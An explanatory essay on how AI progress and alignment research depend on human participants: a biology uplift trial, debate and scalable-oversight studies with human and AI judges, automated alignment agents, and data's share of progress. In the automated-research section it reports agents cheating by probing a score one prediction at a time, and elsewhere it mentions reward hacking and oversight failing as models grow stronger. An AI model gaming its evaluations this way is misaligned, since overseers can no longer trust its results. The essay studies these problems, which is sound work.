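Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology, managed to keep a group without AI for a summer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks related to making a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked without human guidance. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 used laptops and a network that blocked AI, and only four of them later reported having used it occasionally.

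The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily account for a difference of one person.

The trial had so few successes that it could detect only a very large effect. By the usual sample-size formula, groups of this size would reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 22%. Detecting a 1.4-fold rise would take about 1,600 people per group, more than twenty times as many participants in all. The result is therefore good evidence that AI didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that it made no difference.

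Other measures suggested that AI helped a little. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, just short of statistical significance. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers planned this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

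During the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it came to think it was less useful. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The result surprised most of the people who tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts from 77 people before the results were known. They included 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The table gives each group's median forecast of the share of trial participants who would complete all three core tasks.

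| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, although there were only 17 virologists. Across all forecasters, the clearest mistake was expecting 27% of the AI group to succeed, because four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. The trial was weaker evidence against the idea that AI would roughly double the success rate, because its interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

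Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters expected AI's help to grow slowly. They predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

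### What a trial every six months would add

Luca Righetti, one of the researchers, sets out five lessons from the trial in a post for METR. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions for testing AI, cost an estimated $2.9 million, so trials are not necessarily more expensive than benchmarks. Righetti thinks money is less of an obstacle than finding staff who can organise such a complicated study.

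An experienced team could save most of the preparation time. But if the project took 52 weeks, including eight in the laboratory, making everything else ten times faster would still leave it at a little over 12 weeks. That would be too long for most AI releases, since Righetti says companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says participants got access to two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, only in the second half of the trial.

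Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months, separately from the model release schedule. Several models could share one trial, because most costs are fixed and adding a model is fairly simple. In periods of particular concern, organisers could recruit continuously and give each new group the latest models.

One objection to these trials is that their results would always describe old models. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, but the preprint appeared in February 2026, after developers had released more capable systems. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that reviewers may ask for a newer model, but researchers can't rerun a trial as they would a benchmark. They would have to recruit new people.

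Righetti argues that trials can show how to interpret the faster tests. A developer can run a benchmark on a new model almost immediately, but the score alone doesn't show how much the model helps a novice. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet the trial found little or no improvement in the share of novices who completed the core tasks. Further trials with better models could show whether higher scores eventually come with real gains for novices.

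This is a good reason to repeat the trial even when its models are out of date, but only if benchmarks still distinguish between models. Righetti notes that models beat most benchmarks within months. If every new model scores close to 100%, researchers can't use the scores to estimate which one helps novices more. They would need harder benchmarks and would have to test the old models on them too, while those were still available. Two trials a year would also provide only four points of comparison after two years.

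People's skill with AI changes as well. About 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the models diagnose participants' mistakes. More experienced users might do better with the same model, so a result that was accurate in 2025 could understate what people could later do with it. Righetti also wants trials with expert teams, but these teams would be harder to recruit, and their success at new research would be harder to define.

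The proposal depends on a company being able to correct a mistake after release. If a trial finds unexpected danger, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model it still controls, but not on one that people have already downloaded. Safeguards can also take months to build, so Righetti wants companies to develop them before a trial shows they are needed.

### When the length of the trial is part of the question

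Better preparation can't shorten a trial that measures how people change over time. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks to learn how regular use affected loneliness, contact with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot. The trial had to run longer than a single session because habits and dependence take time to develop. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two styles of voice, and to different kinds of conversation. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among the heaviest users.

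People who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign different amounts of use at random and persuade people to keep to them for weeks. They would need a much longer trial to find out whether the effects grow or fade over a year.

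## How much does alignment research depend on human participants?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as people want and on checking whether they do. Some of it uses only models, so it can go as fast as the computers allow. The rest needs people to judge a model's work, supply the values it should follow, or take part in studies of whether using the model harms them.

Researchers need only models when they study a network's internal activity (interpretability), train small models with a known fault to test ways of finding it, or have one model audit another. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten faults in small models, including flattery and deception. Five agents tackled each fault for up to 48 hours. They invented training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip,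 and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved on three to five benchmarks:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score).

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. For all ten faults, the leading method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

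Studies with people usually take longer than studies without them. Data collection for the first debate experiment described below took about seven months. The OpenAI and MIT trial on ChatGPT use and loneliness ran for four weeks.

### Judging work beyond the judge's ability

Scalable oversight is the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people can't easily judge it. The UK's AI Security Institute gives the example of a model writing code for judges who can't tell from reading it whether it will run. If judges can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, RLHF may teach the model only to convince them.

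Researchers test oversight methods with a design called sandwiching, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) turned into an experiment. The model is sandwiched between two groups of people because it has information the non-experts lack but is less reliable than the experts. The non-experts use the method to try to get good work out of the model without the experts' help. The experts then check the result, and the method works if that result is nearly as good as what the experts would have got themselves.

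In a recent version of sandwiching, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert is a user who wants a piece of software but can't fully specify it, and the expert compares the final document with what the user intended. Sandwiching needs experts who can recognise a correct answer, so it can't directly test oversight of a model that is better than every expert.

The 2022 experiment tried the simplest method, letting people question a chatbot before answering. On two sets of hard questions, people with the chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Part of the gain may have come from participants simply giving their own answer when they knew it and trusting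 the chatbot when they didn't. That strategy beats either source alone, but it stops working once the model knows everything the person knows.

### Debate with human judges

In debate, two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would give the honest debater an advantage even when the judge couldn't have found the answer alone.

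Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested the idea with people in every role. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and defended different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story and saw only their arguments and short verified quotations. The comparison was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. The judge's score was

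log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who gives the correct answer 80% scores −0.32 before the penalty. Another round costs 0.05, so it pays only if it raises that probability to about 83%. Without the penalty, a judge could keep a debate going until the debaters had revealed the whole story.

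Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the two methods did equally well, perhaps because GPT-4 wasn't yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving. The 19 participants, mostly from a university debating team, produced the data between February and August 2023, after pilots the previous autumn. Waiting for people took up only part of that time, since the researchers were still changing the design and added consultancy only in June.

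*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters on the same kind of question, so people only had to judge the debates. The researchers recruited 30 judges, kept the 21 who did best in a test phase, and used more than 1,000 hours of their time. Working full time, 21 people could do 1,000 hours in less than two weeks. The researchers also used AI judges.

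| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate added 28 points for both AI and human judges. But its advantage over consultancy was 22 points for AI judges and only 10 for people, because questioning a single expert helped people much more than it helped AI judges. A researcher with only the AI results would have correctly concluded that debate helps, but would have overestimated its advantage over consultancy for human judges.

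### Do results with AI judges carry over to people?

Later that year, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models instead of human judges throughout. It extended the tests from reading to mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend.

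AI judges also let researchers run studies that would take too long with human judges. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) pitted models of many strengths against each other in four games and found that oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Developers can also train models on AI judges' verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that training a model through debate makes it less likely to exploit its grader than training it with ordinary AI feedback.

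In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI judges the same debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The table shows how often they were right.

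| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were too large to attribute to chance. Debate helped people and one of these models but badly misled the other, so the choice of AI judge could have determined the study's conclusion.

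One reason is that the AI judges had already learned most of the answers in training, so a debate could add little. To imitate uninformed people, Carro and colleagues told some AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic. With such a belief, Claude Sonnet 4 answered correctly 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. It may have been following the instruction rather than weighing the arguments. Simulated customers have a similar weakness, since a model can't easily respond as if it lacked information it has.

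The human result is also less precise than it looks. Judging by the percentages, the main debate test had about 92 judges, so their true accuracy after the debate could plausibly be from 47% to 68%. Debate clearly improved on their first answers, but they may still have done no better than chance. The whole study collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models, which shows why researchers are tempted to use AI judges. The extra decisions make the estimates for those models more precise, but they don't show how people would behave.

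AI judges can cheaply reveal obvious flaws in a method, but researchers still have to test the method on people before claiming that it helps people oversee AI.

### More judges, and judges with help

Groups of people can be more accurate than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy after the debate reached 65.3%. But Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the AI Security Institute, warns in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that juries help only when their members make fairly independent mistakes. If each juror has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of seven independent jurors is right 71% of the time. If a common bias cuts each juror's chance to 40% on a particular question, the majority is right only 29% of the time. Voudouris argues that debaters can steer an argument towards points on which jurors share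 such a bias.

Developers could instead give each judge an AI assistant. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 oversight tasks, such as spotting a deceptive answer or an unsafe plan. Majority votes of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and a version of Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of all tasks, the people were right and Claude was wrong, so always relying on whichever was right would raise accuracy to 78.0%.

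Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing, even the best way of choosing between the human and AI answers averaged 0.3 points worse than relying on the better of the two.

People's answers became more like the AI's when it helped them. Without help, people were right on 36.7% of the tasks that Claude got wrong. When they first saw up to three possible answers from Claude, with reasons, the figure fell to 20.6%. With this help, they did better on tasks that Claude got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed (61.7%). A second kind of help, in which Google's Gemini split a task into parts and filled in the ones it was sure of, had a similar effect. The conditions also differed in other ways that the study didn't separate from the help, so the help may not explain the whole drop.

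In a 2025 study by Recchia and colleagues, participants checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching online, and some also had research guidance from GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. In a separate experiment with 192 people, reading arguments for both sides improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall.

These results suggest a limit on how far AI can speed up human oversight. An AI assistant may save a judge time, but if the judge repeats the AI's mistakes, the developer loses much of the benefit of asking a person.

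### Whose values?

Some questions, such as how a chatbot should discuss abortion, have no correct answer for an expert to check. For these questions, researchers need people to say what they want, and people want different things.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recorded the preferences of 1,500 people, focusing on topics that divide cultures. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants from 75 countries first wrote a "constitution" of two to five sentences on how AI should behave. They then started conversations on subjects they chose and rated replies from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each rating is linked to the profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can see who disagrees with whom.

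Ordinary preference training hides this disagreement. Suppose that 80% of one group prefers answer A, 80% of an equally large group prefers answer B, and a developer pools their choices. A reward model trained without data on raters' groups will learn to score the answers as equally good, although each group clearly favors one. More raters would only make that average more precise. Somebody has to decide whether to give the groups different models, find a third answer that both accept, or side with one group.

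Studying small groups also requires large samples. PRISM includes one British and one American sample of 300 people each, matched to the national population in age, gender and ethnicity. A result of 50% in such a sample has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. For a minority that makes up a tenth of the sample, or 30 people, the margin is about 18 points. Simulated people are a poor substitute for additional participants, because digital twins were more accurate for people with moderate politics and higher incomes.

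Developers can also ask the public for principles instead of ratings. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the rules that had broad support. A model can apply such rules to any number of answers, so writing and voting on them takes people much less time than labelling. The method does not settle how to interpret a rule in cases the voters never considered.

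Researchers can use such data for years. *PRISM-X* used the PRISM data in 2026 for experiments on fitting models to individual users, partly because few other datasets were detailed enough. But people's preferences may change as they use AI. In the persuasion trials, a single conversation moved political opinions by several points, although most of the effect faded within months. Ratings collected straight after a conversation may therefore reflect a temporary change, and ratings collected before people had much experience of chatbots may be out of date. To find out which preferences last, researchers have to ask the same people again months later. They also have to decide whether a preference that the AI produced should count.

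### Can a small sample of people check the rest?

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues define alignment as ensuring that AI systems behave in ways people prefer. By this definition, every measure of alignment ultimately depends on people. They note that every stage of current alignment training relies on human judgement, from selecting data to supervising a finished agent, but that researchers have studied the quality of those judgements surprisingly little.

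The opposing view accepts that people set the goal but holds that machines can do most of the work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, offer an example from Anthropic. They studied a stand-in for human oversight in which a small model supplies imperfect labels for training a larger one. They measured success by

performance gap recovered = (result − weak model's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak model's score),

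where the ceiling is the larger model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a result of 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap. Two researchers spent seven days adapting earlier methods and recovered 0.23. Nine AI agents recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

Chen and colleagues also compared their agents with people, paying 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten faults, with up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea for each fault after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But starting the agents from the researchers' ideas gave no better results than letting the agents choose their own.

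People had already done some of the work in both projects. The correct labels in the Anthropic experiment came partly from published collections of human preferences, and people built the benchmarks for flattery and deception. The agents also found ways to cheat, and some worked out the right answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. When the Anthropic team tried one of the best methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from running experiments to designing good evaluations.

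Checking an automated evaluation against human judgment needn't take long. Suppose a model used to detect flattery matches human judgments about 90% of the time. Measuring that rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 385 examples. If three people each spend ten minutes on every example, the work takes about 190 hours, which ten people could finish in a week. The developer could then run the evaluation millions of times, repeating the human check when models or users change.

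The calculation assumes that the human judges are right. This is reasonable for flattery, which a careful reader can usually recognise. But if the flaw is a subtle one in a long proof, the sample would show only whether the machine makes the same mistakes as the judges. The case for small samples is therefore strong for familiar faults but weak for work beyond the judges' ability, where scalable oversight matters most.

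Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that a large part of alignment research belongs to the second group. They worry about "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If developers train research agents to win human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice.

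Combining evidence is one such task. Suppose ten audits each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If the same model ran all ten and misses the same faults each time, the chance could still be 10%. Somebody has to judge where the actual chance falls between those figures before deciding whether to release the audited model. Recruiting more volunteers wouldn't help much, because they would lack the expertise and might share the same biases.

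### Comparison with capability research

Alignment research doesn't use more human labour than capability research. About 50,000 people worked on Anthropic's feedback platforms in a single year, compared with 19 in the debate study by Michael and colleagues and 507 in the one by Carro and colleagues. The two fields differ in how easily researchers can tell whether they have succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capability researchers can usually train a model, test it on a benchmark and try again. Alignment researchers ultimately want to know whether a powerful model will do something harmful after release. They can't safely release it to find out, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, and interpreting that evidence is a fuzzy task.

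Some capabilities research is also slow. For example, a developer who wants an AI tutor whose students remember their lessons has to wait to find out what they remember. Some alignment research is quick, and Chen and colleagues were able to reduce flattery in two days. But most of the capabilities that developers currently compete on, such as coding and mathematics, can be tested automatically. Alignment research therefore probably depends more on slow steps, especially near the end, when somebody has to decide whether the evidence justifies a release. At that point, developers are mostly waiting for expert judgement rather than for volunteers.

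Developers can start some of the slow work before the next model is ready, such as studying whether people can judge debates or surveying what the public wants. Reviewing the evidence about a particular model can't begin until that model exists, and it takes longer as AI agents produce more research for people to read.

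## How much of past AI progress depended on data supplied by people?

Nearly all past AI progress depended on data supplied by people, in the sense that no current language model could exist without text that people wrote. Data that developers paid people to produce probably explains much less of the progress. Better selection of existing text explains an amount between these two. In small models, better selection has improved pretraining since 2019 more than better model design has.

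### What a share of progress could mean

Without text written by people, a language model would have nothing to learn from, because even synthetic text comes from models that learned from human text. Some programs have done without human data, such as one that taught itself two-player Diplomacy, but that game has fixed rules for deciding who wins. The need for human text doesn't show whether data mattered more than other inputs, because there would also be no model without chips. If each input were credited with everything that would be lost without it, data and computing power would each get 100% of the credit.

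A more informative test measures how much better a model becomes when trained on today's data instead of older data, with the same amount of computing. The improvement can come from new human work, but also from software that picks better pages out of an old collection, or from text other models generated.

In the narrowest sense, data supplied by people includes only what developers pay people to produce, such as preference labels, rubrics and tasks for RL environments. This sense matters most for bottlenecks, because developers have to wait for people to produce the data. Its contribution is also the hardest to measure, since few developers publish what they buy or test how a model would perform without it.

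### Seven years of data and models

For an experiment published in September 2026, researchers collected one open model recipe (architecture and training settings) and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was OLMo-2's. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered.

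The researchers trained a small model on each of the 49 combinations, using 3.16 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per model, and ran further tests with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They couldn't compare them by how well each predicted text, because each collection contained different text.

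A compute multiplier is the factor by which an improvement cuts the computation needed to reach a given score. At 10¹⁹ operations, the reported multiplier for the change from 2019 data to 2025 data was 12.0, so a model could match the old score with a twelfth of the computation. The multiplier for the change in recipes was 3.7.

Successive multipliers should multiply together, so the natural way to divide the credit is to compare their logarithms:

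ln 12.0 ÷ (ln 12.0 + ln 3.7) = 2.48 ÷ 3.79 ≈ 66%.

By this measure, data accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. But the calculation assumes that the gains from the two changes multiply to about 44-fold (12.0 × 3.7). When the researchers changed both at once, efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. Random variation is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the low ends of the researchers' ranges for the separate gains still multiply to 26, while the high end of their range for the joint gain is 20.

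The two gains probably overlap, because better data and a better recipe may correct some of the same weaknesses. A modern recipe may also help less in smaller runs, and with the new data a model needs only a twelfth of the computing to match the old score. For the total gain to be 15-fold, the recipe would have to contribute a factor of only 1.25 at that scale, instead of 3.7. The researchers describe the effects as mostly independent because adding one fixed effect for data and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. That doesn't guarantee that the two savings in computing can be multiplied together, since the computing needed to gain an extra point can change with scale.

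Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a similar shortfall when they tested changes to model design. Multiplying the gains from the individual changes gave a factor of 21.7, but making all the changes together gave a factor of only 7.9.

Because the gains overlap, data's share also depends on which change comes first. Suppose the separate gains from data and the recipe are both measured from the 2019 combination. If data improves first, it contributes a factor of 12 to the 15-fold gain, or 92% on a logarithmic scale. If the recipe improves first, better data adds a factor of only about four, or 52%. The average is 72%. Data accounts for more than half of the gain in either order, but the 66% figure is less precise than it looks.

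None of this gain came from paying people to write or label text. Most of the collections were different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the experiment left out expert-written data and new ways of generating synthetic text. Automated researchers could do much of this kind of work by trying different selections and testing the resulting models, without waiting for anyone. But there is a limit to how much filtering can improve a fixed archive.

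The result may also differ for large models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the computing for a leading model in 2023 at 1.3 × 10²² operations, more than a thousand times the experiment's largest budget. Small models have little capacity to spare for useless text, so they may benefit more from careful filtering. A large model needs so much text that strict filtering can force the developer to repeat the same pages many times. Much research on model design has also gone into making very large training runs possible, and an experiment with small runs can't measure that contribution.

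The choice of benchmarks also matters. Models trained on The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, patents and legal opinions, scored much worse than models trained on the older pages linked from Reddit. The benchmarks mostly test the kind of English found on ordinary web pages, so The Pile's extra coverage did little to raise scores.

A rough estimate from a real example gives data a smaller share. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a roughly 600-fold drop in seven years. The post's breakdown, which is explicitly a guess, is a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering optimisations and 8 from better data. If hardware is excluded, data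 would account for 45% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale (ln 8 ÷ ln 100).

### Why other studies give data less credit

Gundlach and colleagues studied a longer period, from 2012 to 2023, and attributed most of the progress to two changes in how developers build models. They estimated that the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 3,360. Replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 352. Correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text cut it by another factor of 3.7. Together these changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

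Both changes help more in larger training runs. In the team's tests, the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. The factor of 352 is an extrapolation of this trend from models with at most 29 million parameters to the largest runs of 2023.

They did not test different datasets. They judged from other people's work that better data had contributed a factor of at most about 3, but left it out of their total because they considered it too uncertain. An earlier study estimated total progress over the period at 22,000-fold, 6.5 times their figure. Even if better data explained the whole difference, it would account for only 19% of that progress on a log scale (ln 6.5 ÷ ln 22,000).

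The starting date explains much of the contrast with the 2026 experiment. That experiment starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it misses the largest change in model design. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the reference point matters by measuring a single series of modern models against two of them. The series gains 63% in efficiency a year when measured against LSTMs, but nothing after the first step when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

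Some of the progress counted as algorithmic also depended on data. Under the older rule for balancing model size and training text, developers trained models that were too large on too little text. To benefit from the corrected rule, they needed more text for a given amount of computing, which they could get quickly because people had already written it.

Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI concludes that better data and these scale-dependent changes were both important. Ho's best guess is that the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. At tenfold a year, training would have become a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model. Ho finds that hard to explain by model design alone, because the two designs are too similar.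 He also notes that capabilities kept improving in the most recent year without much growth in training computing power, which is easier to explain by better data than by changes that need ever-larger training runs.

One argument for the importance of data rests on pairs of models with similar designs but very different abilities. Alibaba's Qwen3 uses almost the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 and performs far better. Qwen3's developers used both more and better text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quality. Much of the newer data also consists of mathematics, code and factual questions that resemble the benchmarks, so the difference in benchmark scores probably exaggerates the difference in what the models can do elsewhere.

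Models may have produced some of this improved data. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. The teacher had learned from human text, but nobody had to write anything new to train DistilBERT.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give most of the credit to computing power. They compared the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their model of a score y is

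ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + effect of computing + effect of release period + effect of developer + remainder.

Researchers found that computing explained 80% to 90% of performance among the best models. The computing used for the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while progress shared across the industry contributed a factor of only 7.5.

However, they calculated each model's computing as 6 × parameters × training tokens, so training on more text counts as using more computing. By their estimates, training a model of the same size on ten times as much text would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Under this formula, the whole gain would count as a gain from computing, even though the developer also had to find the extra text.

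In the study, the gain from better text appears as shared progress if every developer adopts the same filtering method, or as a company's "secret sauce" if only that company has a good dataset. Microsoft had the largest advantage of the second kind, using computing about 60 times as efficiently as small developers. Its Phi models are a well-known example of training on synthetic data, so data may explain much of this advantage. The study is good evidence that the best models needed far more computing, but it can't show how much data contributed.

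### What developers spend on people and on chips

Spending gives some idea of how much developers rely on new human work. The data company Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that make AI models, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. In the same six months, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing, mostly for research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Even if all of the roughly $559 million Mercor received from model makers had come from Anthropic, it would have equalled about 6% of Anthropic's computing spending, and Mercor's largest customers also include OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

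Developers also buy data from other companies, so Mercor's revenue doesn't cover everything they spend. Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 put an upper limit on what one developer spent on human data. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports total operating expenses of $17.5 billion, including a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion and staff $1.7 billion. If staff costs don't include the donation charge, about $3.9 billion is left for everything else. Human data therefore cost at most about 40% as much as computing, and probably far less, because the $3.9 billion also covers expenses such as marketing and lawyers.

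Spending on human data may still be growing almost as fast as spending on compute. Mercor, which supplies human data, earned 70% more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, an annual rate about 3.4 times the previous year's. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts that company's compute spending at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Mercor is growing unusually fast, however, so the market for human data as a whole has probably grown more slowly.

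Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, reach the opposite conclusion, estimating that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. For labelling, they added up the estimated revenue of major suppliers, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. For computing, they counted only the final training runs of leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They left out the cost of building data centres and of all the research before each final run.

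Final training runs took about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024, according to an estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers. If 10% is typical of the models Zhu and Kang counted, labelling cost about 0.3 times as much as all research computing. If MiniMax's 23% is typical, it cost about 0.7 times as much. Comparing labelling with all research computing is fairer than comparing it with final runs alone, because developers also use human data in experiments and in models they never release.

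Zhu and Kang's examples of individual models have the same limitation. MiniMax spent about $500,000 on computing to train its M1 model by reinforcement learning, using roughly 140,000 examples. If people had made all of these examples at an assumed $100 each, they would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. But that is only a tenth of the $141 million MiniMax spent on research computing in about a year. MiniMax also didn't say that people had made all the examples.

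Zhu and Kang's estimate is more useful for a small team that adapts an existing model. The additional training for SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, required only $360 of computing. Zhu and Kang estimate that its 600 high-quality examples cost about $60,000. Human data can easily be the largest expense for such a team, because someone else has already paid for the original model.

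Even an accurate budget doesn't show how much each input contributed. Developers got much of their pretraining text almost free, but they couldn't have built language models without it. A budget is more useful for estimating the effects of small changes. If a company divides its money sensibly, the last dollar it spends on human data should help about as much as the last dollar it spends on computing. If it spends 6% as much on data as on computing, raising its data budget by 10% should help about as much as raising its computing budget by 0.6%. This reasoning fails if the company can't find enough qualified people, because it would then want to buy more data than it can get.

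One sceptical estimate is that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company held its spending on human labelling and data writing at about $100 million a year. A year's worth of progress would then take less than 16 months. The estimate is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, but several arguments support it.

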